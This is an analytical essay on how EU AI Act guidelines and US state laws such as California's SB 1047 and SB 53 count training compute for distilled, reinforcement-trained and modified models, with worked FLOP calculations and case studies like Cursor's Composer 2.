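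Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model teaches a new model with 10 billion parameters, using 1 trillion tokens. The student generates nothing itself, so the last term is zero:

6 × 10^10 × 10^12 + 2 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP

Running the teacher takes more than three times as much compute as training the student. Under the EU's rules the total should be the same, because the annex excludes the teacher's training but not its forward passes. The pruned model was the same size as the student, came from the same large model and trained on the same number of new tokens, but its total was about 77 times higher.

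The rules differ again when the student trains on the teacher's text. Erben and colleagues exclude the generation of reusable text, which they compare to human writing, although they note that Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation as compute to count. They also object that the compute per usable sample depends on how many samples a developer rejects. That is true, but a developer that generates its own data can still count the compute by logging every sample, including the rejected ones.

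The table shows the totals for a model with 10 billion parameters. In the first three rows, the developer trained the large model itself.

| How the developer made the small model | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned the large model and retrained it | 2.0 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Trained it on the large model's probabilities | 2.6 × 10^23 | 2.6 × 10^23 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
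| Trained it on private text from the large model | 2.6 × 10^23 | 6.0 × 10^22 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Trained it on public text from another company's model | 6.0 × 10^22 | 6.0 × 10^22 | 6.0 × 10^22 |

The Commission's exclusion of public data also gives developers an odd incentive to publish large private datasets they have generated, because doing so can remove the compute used to generate them from their totals. This compute can be significant. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, although it calls that model an extreme case. Epoch AI's totals leave out synthetic data generation, so researchers who use them to check a declared EU figure should expect some differences.

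### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, generating attempts can take more compute than training on them. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts, and its developer trains on the most informative 1 trillion. Generation takes 2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and training takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Generation is 77% of the total of 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

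If the developer had trained on every attempt, generation would have been a quarter of the operations but a larger share of the chips' time, because producing text one token at a time leaves much of their capacity idle. An estimate based on hardware therefore needs a separate utilisation figure for generation.

Both the Commission and Erben and colleagues would count the generation compute here. The attempts come from the model in training and depend on its current state, so they pass the second question in the test. Erben and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself and searched through many possible continuations before each move. Choosing one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, so counting only the training would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

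If the same model had written the same 10 trillion tokens as a general dataset for a later model, Erben and colleagues would not count the generation at all, even though only the intended use would differ. The Commission is more consistent because it counts the compute in both cases, as long as the data stays private. *Beyond Training* (2026) says existing thresholds do not address inference, the compute a finished model uses to produce answers. In the EU, that is true of answers to customers but not of outputs that become private training data.

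Reward models are a larger gap because the compute used to train them doesn't count, even though the quality of their scores largely determines what the main model learns. The compute used for scoring should count under the Commission's general rule, and a reward model with 100 billion parameters that scored all 10 trillion tokens would use another 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Developers also use models to build practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2. Epoch AI notes that current counting rules do not capture this work neatly.

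### Why copied weights count for more than outputs

A model built from another model's weights inherits all of that model's training compute, while a model trained on its outputs inherits almost none. There are practical reasons for counting this way. Developers who copy weights know which model they came from and can at least estimate its training compute from published details, but developers who train on outputs may not know the source model or its compute. Erben and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, a dataset built with 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. The public web also contains a lot of AI-generated text, so if training on outputs meant inheriting the source model's compute, almost every new model would inherit the compute of several of the largest models.

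A student acquires only some of the original model's abilities, while a copy of the weights has all of them. Erben and colleagues know of no reliable way to convert an improvement from an outside model into an amount of compute. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a US security think tank, explains that measuring the student's gain directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. For a large model, each run could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

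Counting a teacher's training can become circular. Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from DeepSeek-R1, and that V3's widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out R1's training. But DeepSeek had built R1 on V3's base model, so adding the two models' totals would count V3's pre-training twice. As with merged models, counting each training run once avoids this double counting.

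The main objection is that a model's outputs can transfer a great deal to another model. CNAS describes how outputs can help at every stage of training, from supplying pre-training data to scoring attempts. According to Anthropic, three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, had more than 16 million unauthorised exchanges with its Claude models. One estimate puts those exchanges at 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, compared with about 6.4 billion in the dataset used to fine-tune DeepSeek-R1.

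Anthropic does not publish how many parameters Claude uses per token. If we guess 100 billion, generating 400 billion tokens would have taken 8 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 1.4% of the estimate for Kimi K2.5. Even a rule that counts the compute used to generate outputs would therefore add very little for the largest known case of this kind.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) on the same practice adds that a student can acquire the teacher's core capabilities without its safety measures. Such a student may need more regulatory attention than a straightforward copy.

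Most distillation is legitimate, however. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) said that large AI companies routinely distil their own best models into cheaper ones, as Google does for its Gemini Flash series, and that academics use distillation too. A company that distils its own model has the teacher's training records, so the practical reasons for leaving out the teacher's compute mostly disappear. The Commission seems to have changed its mind on this point. Casper and colleagues cite its 2025 draft as supporting the inclusion of teacher models, but the final annex excludes the parent's training "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model".

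I think the exclusion is sensible for outputs from another company's model, but hard to defend for outputs from a company's own. Replacing it is difficult. Adding the teacher's full compute, as Casper and colleagues would, gives a tiny student the same total as a frontier model. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest regulating a student whenever its teacher exceeded the threshold, which avoids the need for a sum. This rule would also cover tiny students, so it would need a minimum size. New York has a clause on distilled models.

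Any such rule would rely on developers to report their teacher models honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to verify that developers have not used distillation to avoid a threshold.

### Crediting developers with the compute they saved

Pistillo and Villalobos also propose adjusting the thresholds themselves. If reusing a model lets a developer reach a given capability with a tenth of the compute, the threshold for that developer should be ten times lower. They suggest a reduction of up to about tenfold for distillation and two related techniques that speed up reinforcement learning. "Kickstarting" uses trained agents as teachers, and "reincarnation" builds on earlier training instead of starting again. A tenfold reduction would lower the EU threshold to 10^24 FLOP. For enlarged models, they propose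 a saving of 20–76%.

The saving that matters here is A ÷ C, where C is the compute a developer actually used and A is the compute it would have needed to reach the same performance from scratch. Much of the evidence for the tenfold figure measures something else:

| Evidence | Reported result | Saving compared with training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 7.5 times smaller than its teacher | not given |
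| Orca | 10 times less compute than ChatGPT | not given |
| MiniMA | 50 times less compute than its teacher | not given |
| MiniLLM | same performance with 60% less compute | 2.5 times |
| Kickstarting | same performance in 9.58 times fewer steps | about 10 times, in steps |
| Reincarnation | less compute than training from scratch | 10–15 times to match the earlier model, 2–5 times to surpass it |

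That a student model is smaller than its teacher or uses less compute proves little unless it is equally good. Size is also a poor proxy for training compute. DistilBERT, an early student, was 40% smaller than its teacher BERT, but Epoch AI reports that it took only 3% of BERT's training compute and kept 97% of its capabilities. Its developers also initialized it with some of BERT's layers, so under the EU's rules it would inherit BERT's compute anyway.

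The two results near ten come from reinforcement-learning research published in 2018 and 2022, not from large language models. The kickstarting figure counts training steps, so it leaves out the compute used to run the teachers. The reincarnation figure of 10–15 applies to matching the earlier model. The loophole that worries Pistillo and Villalobos involves a developer improving on its existing model, so the figure of 2–5 for surpassing the earlier model is more relevant.

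MiniLLM is the only language-model result in the table that compares students with equally good models trained without a teacher, and it gives a factor of 2.5. That would support an EU threshold of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for distilled models, rather than 10^24. The student in the earlier example would fall below both thresholds, since it used 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP to learn from a teacher trained with 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

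The evidence on enlarged models is better, because most of the experiments compare compute at equal performance. The highest saving, 76%, was for DeiT-B, an image model. For language models, the same experiment found savings of 39% for a version of BERT and 60% for a small GPT model. The other studies that Pistillo and Villalobos cite mostly found savings between 22% and 55%. These models were tiny by current standards. Pistillo and Villalobos also plot results in which enlarged models needed about 50% less compute, counting the compute used to train the small model, which was 1% of the total.

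A 50% saving matches Pistillo and Villalobos's main proposal for the EU, a threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP for enlarged models. Their stricter option of 2 × 10^24 FLOP depends on the image result. They acknowledge that these experiments were not designed to measure savings for this purpose, and they call for more precise estimates.

The saving also depends on how much training the small model had already received. In the experiment with a 50% saving, training the small model took almost no compute. In the earlier example, it took 6.0 × 10^24 of the 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which the EU's cumulative count already includes. Applying the full 50% reduction to that count would mean assuming the developer had saved half the compute, when more than half of the total had gone into the small model.

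## How large a modification must be to count

In the EU, how large a modification must be to create duties for a developer depends on who does the training. If the original provider trains its own model further, the new compute counts toward that model's total, regardless of the modification's size. If another company does the training, the European Commission generally sets the threshold at one third of the original model's training compute.

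### The original provider's running total

The European Commission treats a model as beginning with the large pre-training run that builds its general capabilities. It counts everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, as development of the same model, along with any work another company does on the provider's behalf. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers distil, compress and merge weights so often that it found it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

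The provider must estimate the cumulative total before the large run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's life. It keeps one set of documentation for the model and updates it as the model changes. A provider of a model with systemic risk must also assess the risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions.

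Under the guidelines, a developer can apparently double a model's training compute without creating a new model. Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 through two large training stages of about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP each, and Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 apparently count as one model with a total of 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission could instead treat the second stage as another large pre-training run, which would begin a new model. It has not said how large continued pre-training must be to count as another large pre-training run.

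### The test for everyone else

Formally, a downstream modification counts if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission uses one third of the original model's training compute as an "indicative criterion" for such a change. In *General-purpose AI models*, the law firm CMS also interprets significant change as the test and the one-third threshold as a rule of thumb.

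The European Commission's *General FAQ* has a stricter version, in which modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third. A company that makes a small but important change, such as training away a model's safety behaviour, could therefore become a provider under the guidelines but not under the FAQ. Neither text is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

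It isn't always clear who the modifier is. A customer may fine-tune a closed model through the provider's online interface without holding the weights. The Commission decides these cases individually and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. On that basis, the provider could count as the modifier, and the fine-tuning would count as further training of its own model.

### Why one third

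The Commission expects a modification of this size to change a model significantly, and it uses that expectation to justify each of the duties. Regulators need up-to-date information about how the model behaves, and so do companies that build on it. Training on this scale probably uses a lot of new data, which justifies a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. If the model has systemic risk, the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the effect of so much extra training when it assessed the model's risks.

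These are good reasons to have a threshold, but they would support a quarter or a half just as well. The Commission cites no experiment in which models changed significantly at one third but not below it.

Because the limit is one-third of the original model's training compute, the absolute amount varies widely. For an original of 10^23 FLOP, the limit is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which a hundred A100 chips would reach in just under four weeks at 50% utilisation. For an original of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the limit is 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. A company could add 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP to that larger model without meeting the one-third criterion, although a model trained from scratch with the same compute would be at sixteen times the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

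### When the original figure is unknown

Many providers keep their training compute secret. If a modifier cannot reasonably know the figure and cannot estimate it, the European Commission replaces the ratio with a fixed amount. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it does not.

These fallback amounts are right for the smallest models in each class and too strict for the rest. They are too low by a factor equal to the original's compute divided by the threshold for its class. An original of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is 50 times the systemic-risk threshold, so the fallback is 50 times lower than one third of the original's compute. For an original of 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP without systemic risk, it is 60 times lower. The exception is a model that the Commission has designated as having systemic risk despite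 a total below 10^25 FLOP, where the fallback is more lenient than one third of the original's compute.

A strict fallback gives the modifier a reason to find out the real figure, whereas the summed test in the 2025 draft discouraged this.

The jump between the two fallback amounts is harder to defend. Suppose a company adds 10^24 FLOP to a model whose original compute it cannot estimate. That is 30 times the fallback amount if the original has no systemic risk, so the company becomes a provider. If the original does have systemic risk, the same addition is less than a third of the fallback amount, and the company has no duties under the fallback rule, not even to document what it changed.

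### What follows on each side of the line

For a model without systemic risk, the new provider needs to document only its own changes. It also needs a copyright policy, a public summary covering the data it used, and a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. If it publishes the modified model under a free and open-source licence without charging for it, it needs only the copyright policy and the summary.

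If the original has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. Its new provider must then notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The final guidelines leave out the draft's requirement to reassess the whole modified model, but it is hard to see how anyone could assess a modification's risks separately from the model it changed.

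It is unclear who is responsible for modifications below the one-third threshold. Orrick interprets the Commission's silence to mean that the original provider remains responsible for compliance, even when it had no part in the modification. But the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider what they changed, so Orrick suggests that providers add reporting duties and audit rights to their licences. That could work for a commercial model, but a provider that adds such terms to an open licence may lose the Act's open-source exemptions. For a published model such as Kimi K2.5, there may be nobody who both has the duty to update the documentation and knows what changed.

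### What the April 2025 draft would have done

In the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), the AI Office first used fixed amounts, set at a third of the compute threshold for each class of model rather than a third of the original model's compute. It also applied the test to original providers.

| Who trains the model further | April 2025 draft | Final guidelines |
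|---|---|---|
| Original provider | New model above about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for basic duties, or 3 × 10^24 for systemic-risk duties | Always the same model |
| Modifier of a model without systemic risk | Basic duties above about 3 × 10^21 | Provider above one third of the original |
| Modifier of a model with systemic risk | Basic duties above about 3 × 10^21, systemic-risk duties above 3 × 10^24 | Provider with systemic-risk duties above one third of the original |
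| Modifier who takes a smaller model past 10^25 | Systemic-risk duties, if the modifier knows or should know the original's compute | No separate test |

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts, wrongly states that the draft set the threshold at a third of the original model's compute and that the final text kept it. For an original model trained with 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the draft threshold for basic duties was about 0.05% of the original's compute, and the final threshold is about 600 times higher.

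The draft amount would have worked especially badly for providers that update their models often. A provider with a model trained on 10^25 FLOP would have created a new model, needing its own documentation, each time it added 0.03% to that compute. If each of Cursor's frequent releases added 0.1% to the roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP behind Composer 2.5, each would have added more than ten times the draft amount.

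Raising the threshold for a general-purpose model from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP would have eased this only slightly. The Commission made that change because some of the small models it had used as examples came from non-commercial researchers, and it didn't consider them representative.

The advantage of a fixed amount is that a modifier can check it against its own logs without knowing anything about the original model. California's legislature chose a fixed amount in Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos explain that, under the bill, fine-tuning a model already above 10^26 operations would have created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. For models of that size, a fixed amount near a third of the threshold is much more reasonable than 3 × 10^21 operations.

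### The legal position in late 2026

The one-third test is still EU guidance. The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) on 18 July 2025, when it had approved only their content. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025) dates their formal enactment to November 2025.

Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two later dates for the guidelines, 28 April and 18 July 2026. These are probably errors rather than signs of a revision, because the Commission's own page still has the 2025 date and Mayer Brown describes the same 10^23 threshold. The Commission has said it will review the guidelines when experience or technology requires it.

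The 2026 amendments to the AI Act, Regulation 2026/1744, became applicable on 27 July 2026. None of the changes Mayer Brown lists affects when a modifier becomes the provider of a general-purpose model. They include later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, a ban on apps that produce intimate images of people without their consent, and relief for somewhat larger companies.

The European Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, only began on 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers where those discussions are not enough. No published decision appears to have applied the one-third test to a particular company.

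Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that someone who modifies one of these models now may already have duties, while the original provider doesn't yet have to produce the documentation that would help with them.

### Gaps in the one-third test

Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it with 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. But the modification used only 31% as much compute as the original training, so the modifier is not a provider under the one-third criterion. The original provider's own model is still at 8 × 10^24, so neither company has to notify the Commission. The original provider would have had to if it had done the additional training itself.

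The gap exists for any original between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and a single modification can take the total to almost 1.33 × 10^25. The summed test in the draft would have closed the gap if the modifier knew the original's compute. The Commission can still act, because the one-third threshold is only indicative and because it can designate a model as having systemic risk. But it would first have to find out about the model, which nobody has a duty to report.

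**Repeated modifications.** Suppose the company modifies the same model twice, using 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP each time. Each round is about 19% of the original compute, and together they are 37.5%. Orrick notes that the Commission has not said whether to add them. Adding them seems the better reading, because the Commission treats everything an original provider does to its model as one continuous development, and it would be odd to let a modifier start again from zero after each round.

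The Commission has not said which model is the "original" when a second company modifies an already modified model, and the answer can decide whether that company passes the one-third threshold. On one reading, which fits the guidelines fairly well, the answer depends on whether the first company passed the threshold. If it did, it became the provider of the modified model, with duties of its own, so the second company should measure against that model. If it did not, it did not become a provider, so the second company should measure against the model the first company started from.

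If one company modifies an original model of 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP using 2.4 × 10^24 (40%), and another company then adds 2.5 × 10^24, the second modification is 30% of the new total of 8.4 × 10^24 and stays under the limit. If the first modification had been 1.8 × 10^24 (30%), the second company would still measure against 6.0 × 10^24, and its 2.5 × 10^24 would be 42%, over the limit. Under this reading, a larger earlier modification strangely lets the next company add more compute before reaching the limit.

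The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. For the original model's 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the margin is 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly as large as the whole modification. The error in a ratio can be larger than 30% because it combines the errors in two estimates. If a company reports 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP for its modification and 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP for the original, the reported ratio is 30%, but the true ratio could be from 16% to 56%.

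The uncertainty is smaller if the modifier estimates both figures from the model's design, because an error in the parameter count cancels out of the ratio. This works only if the modification is ordinary training and the original provider has published how many tokens it trained the model on.

**Reinforcement learning.** For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. In the earlier example, generating the attempts took 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP and training on a tenth of them took 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Suppose a modifier did this work on a model originally trained with 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP. If both amounts count, the modification used 43% as much compute as the original training. If only the training counts, it used 10%. The guidelines do not settle which figure a modifier should use.

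Some modifications use very little compute but greatly change a model's behaviour. Endal and colleagues, who advise companies on compliance, say that the AI Office heard this objection during its consultation and acknowledged it. They describe two ways for a company to respond. It can document every adaptation as though the duties applied, or it can assume they apply only if the change passes the one-third compute threshold or clearly alters the model's behaviour, generality or risks. The first option adds little work, since most of the documentation is useful anyway, but it works only for companies that want to comply.

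### The 15% proposal

Pistillo and Villalobos set their line by asking how much extra training makes a detectable difference. They use data from the Chinchilla study, a 2022 paper on how best to divide compute between a model's size and its training data. In that data, they put the normal variation in a model's test error at about 1%. To be 95% sure that extra training has helped, they look for a fall of about two standard deviations, or 2%. With the exponent of 0.15 in their scaling law, the necessary increase r is given by:

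r^(−0.15) = 0.98

r = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

This is a 14.4% increase, which they round up to 15%. A modification can therefore be detectable and still fall well below the EU's one-third threshold.

The calculation is correct, but the result is sensitive to its assumptions. If the errors of the original and modified models each vary by 1%, the difference between them varies by about 1.4%. Error would then have to fall by about 2.8%, which takes 21% more compute. With an exponent of 0.10 instead of 0.15, even a 2% fall would take 22% more compute.

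A more serious problem is that the Chinchilla law has a floor, error that remains however much compute a developer uses. The exponent of about 0.15 applies only to the error above the floor. If the floor made up 80% of a model's error, a 2% fall overall would require a 10% fall in the rest. The modifier would then have to double the compute to make a detectable difference (0.90^(−1/0.15) ≈ 2.0). The 80% is only an illustration, but on this measure 15% looks too low.

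On other measures it looks too high. The law describes pre-training, whereas fine-tuning usually has a narrower aim than predicting general text. Pistillo and Villalobos plot three families of fine-tuned models, two trained to follow instructions and one trained on mathematics. Fine-tuning used less than 10% of the original compute in every case, and it could still significantly affect test scores. They also cite UL2R, a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with between 0.1% and 1% of the pre-training compute.

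The 15% line therefore makes most sense for the loophole that Pistillo and Villalobos had in mind, where a developer continues training on general data and calls it fine-tuning. In Cursor's experiment on a smaller model, more continued pre-training led to better results later, which gives some support for applying a compute threshold to it. A single percentage works much less well for targeted fine-tuning, because the choice of data can matter more than the amount of compute.

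Unlike under the EU rule, passing the proposal's 15% mark doesn't by itself give the modifier any duties. The fine-tuning then counts towards the total, and the duties begin if the total exceeds the compute threshold. Because instalments count together, the company that made two modifications of 19% could not have avoided the rule by dividing the work.

In the example of 8 × 10^24 FLOP plus 2.5 × 10^24, the modification exceeds 15% of the original compute, so a 10^25 threshold would apply to the full 1.05 × 10^25. A smaller gap remains for original models trained with between 8.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning that stays below 15% could bring their total past the threshold, to almost 1.15 × 10^25 at most, without being counted.

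One of the paper's examples doesn't follow from the 15% rule. Pistillo and Villalobos applied the rule to the 10^26 FLOP threshold in a US executive order, since revoked, and wrote that models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would fall within it. But adding 15% to such a model's compute gives only about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The original model would need about 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP for a 15% modification to reach the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos may have taken 15% of the threshold instead of 15% of the model's compute.

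The slip affects their argument that the rule would be easy to enforce, which they supported by counting fewer than ten developers of models above 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. With the correct figure of 8.7 × 10^25, they would have found even fewer. But the count includes only companies that had trained large models themselves, so it leaves out anyone who starts from a smaller open model and adds several times its original compute, which seemed unlikely when the paper appeared in early 2025.

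### How large modifications are now

In its April 2025 draft, the AI Office assumed that no downstream modification yet changed systemic risk significantly. The final guidelines, published three months later, say that few modifications may meet the one-third criterion, which they call "primarily forward-looking". That expectation fitted the evidence available then, including research cited by Pistillo and Villalobos in which fine-tuning sometimes cost less than 0.01% as much as pre-training.

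Developers usually report later training compute as a share of the total, but the EU and the 15% proposal both measure it against the original model's training compute. If later training is a share s of the total, it is s ÷ (1 − s) of the original. The EU's threshold of one third of the original is therefore 25% of the total, and the proposed 15% threshold is about 13% of the total.

| Model | Later training as a share of the total | Later training compared with the starting model |
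|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 20% | 25% |
| Composer 2 (March 2026) | 75% | 300% |
| Composer 2.5 (May 2026) | 85% | 567% |

DeepSeek built R1 from its own model, so it was never a downstream modifier. If another company had done the same training, the modification would have been above the 15% line but below the EU's one-third line. Both Composer models are far above both lines. They show that a company could exceed the one-third line several times over within a year of the guidelines, but not that large modifications are common, because both models come from a single company that chose to publish its figures.

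### Composer 2 as a test case

Reports of what Cursor disclosed about Composer 2 differ slightly. eWeek reports Lee Robinson as saying that a quarter of the compute came from the base model, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that a quarter of the pre-training did. If The Decoder's wording is right, Cursor's reinforcement learning would be added to the other three quarters, so its modification would exceed 300% of the original compute. The modification would be below one third of the original compute only if the base model accounted for more than 75% of the total.

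How Cursor counts reinforcement learning probably doesn't change this. Even if only direct weight updates count, they would exceed a third of the original compute as long as they made up more than a ninth of Cursor's. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes continued pre-training as well as reinforcement learning, and nearly all the compute for continued pre-training goes into weight updates.

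The total of about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP is less certain because it assumes that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on 30 trillion tokens. Digital Applied (2026) gives 15.5 trillion, which seems to leave out the later stage of Moonshot's training. With that lower figure and the 32 billion active parameters that Build Fast with AI (2026) also reports, the base model would come to 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP and Composer 2 to 1.2 × 10^25. Composer 2 would still be above the systemic-risk threshold, but only because its total includes Moonshot's compute, since Cursor's own part would be 8.9 × 10^24.

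Cursor also seems to be the modifier under the guidelines. Moonshot said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI's training platform under an authorised commercial partnership, so the weights may have been on Fireworks' computers. But Cursor designed the training and sells the result as its own product, so it was hardly acting on Moonshot's behalf. Offering the model inside its own software also counts as placing it on the market, if EU customers can use it.

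Cursor's best argument would be that Composer 2 is not a general-purpose model. In *Model Drop*, handyai (2026) describes Composer 2's successor as a text-only model for coding, and the AI Office accepted in its April 2025 draft guidelines that a model trained only on code might be too narrow to qualify. However, the final guidelines drop that example and treat code as a kind of text. The argument is also weaker because Composer 2 began as Kimi K2.5, which had broad abilities before Cursor specialised it. Classification under the Act depends on what a model can competently do, however its developer markets it, so Cursor would have to show that Composer 2 had lost most of those abilities.

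If that argument fails, Cursor is the provider of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Act presumes that the model has systemic risk. The one-third test works well here because it puts the duty to assess that risk on the company that did most of the training. Moonshot had no such duty for Kimi K2.5, whose training compute was below the threshold.

It is less clear how to treat Cursor's later updates, because the Commission dates a model's life from its large pre-training run and Cursor never did one. The natural solution is to treat Cursor like any other provider from the moment it passes one third, so that the frequent updates to Composer 2 all belong to one model. Composer 2.5 is harder to classify, because *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes it as a fresh start from Kimi K2.5's open weights, using the same methods as Composer 2. It is probably a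 separate modification of Kimi K2.5, and therefore a separate model. If Cursor had continued from Composer 2 instead, it might have produced a very similar product that the Commission would treat as the same model as Composer 2.

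## Whose compute counts when a law sets a total

A company that adds 10^24 operations to an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 has added 0.5% of the original compute, far below the EU's one-third threshold. American laws each set an absolute total instead, usually 10^26 operations, so whether a company is covered depends on which operations count toward the total and who is held responsible for it. Lawmakers have changed these rules several times since 2023, and the wording of the main US law in force, California's SB 53, can be read in two ways on this point.

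### Fine-tuning before SB 53

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold applied until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. As Pistillo and Villalobos point out, it was unclear whether fine-tuning counted. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25. The developer must report the model if "trained" covers all training, which totals 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but not if it covers only the initial run. Nobody had to settle the question, because no known model had passed 10^26 operations by the end of 2024 and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

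California's legislature addressed fine-tuning directly in SB 1047, but only for models that were already large. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the June 2024 version, calls a model "covered" if a developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million. Under the rule mentioned earlier, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations also produced a covered model, and whoever did the fine-tuning was its developer. Fine-tuning with less compute produced only a "covered model derivative", and the original developer had to take reasonable precautions against serious harm from derivatives as well as from its own model.

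The fine-tuning route applied only to models fine-tuned from a covered model. Suppose one company trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tuned it with 5 × 10^25. The total would be 1.4 × 10^26, but the result would not be covered, because the starting model was not covered and neither company passed 10^26 alone. If the starting model had instead taken 1.1 × 10^26 operations and the fine-tuning 3 × 10^25, the total would be the same but the result would be covered (leaving aside the cost conditions).

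If the first route added fine-tuning to the original run, the uncovered model would count as "trained using" 1.4 × 10^26 operations. But every fine-tuned copy of a covered model would also exceed 10^26 automatically, so the 3 × 10^25 figure and the category of derivatives would have had no purpose. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a May 2024 draft also covered models that developers could expect to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. That test could have applied to the uncovered model, but the legislature dropped it.

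The bill also didn't explain how to treat several fine-tunings in a row. Suppose three companies in turn fine-tune a covered model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations each. Their total of 3.6 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold, though each company is well below it. The bill's definition of a derivative is based on how much fine-tuning a copy has had, which suggests a running total. But its definition of a developer refers to one person's fine-tuning, which suggests counting each company separately. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no court had to decide between the two readings.

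### The two definitions in SB 53

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, took effect on 1 January 2026. The executive order left open whether fine-tuning counts; under SB 53, it does. But the law's two definitions, both reproduced on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, are hard to apply together when more than one company trains a model.

The first is about the model. A "frontier model" is a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The total includes the original run and any later material changes, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

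The other defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the 10^26 definition.

On the inherited-total reading, a company that modifies someone else's model counts the compute used to train the original model as well as its own. Anyone who trains a model past 10^26 operations, or further trains one that is already past it, is therefore a frontier developer. On the own-compute reading, the company is a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10^26 operations itself.

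*More on SB 53*, a newsletter post from shortly before the law passed, takes the own-compute view and concludes that companies customising someone else's model have no obligations. A commenter challenged this by asking why, if the total includes the original training run, that run would not also count for someone who fine-tunes.

Published guides lean towards the inherited-total reading. Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53*, a law firm's compliance guide, describes the compute as cumulative and advises companies to estimate it for every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also calls it cumulative. Neither guide covers models trained in turn by different companies, so they are weak evidence of what the law means in that case. A cautious company that followed the Nelson Mullins checklist would still collect the figures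 that the inherited-total reading requires.

The own-compute reading fits the definition of a developer better. The definition covers "a person who has trained a frontier model" but adds a condition about how much compute the person has used. That condition would be unnecessary if inherited compute were enough, and a company that downloads a model has not used the compute that went into it.

Another possible explanation is that the extra words address timing, not whose compute counts. A developer that has only just begun a large run doesn't have a frontier model yet, and "intends to use" brings it under the law. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the law makes "the person" the one who uses the compute.

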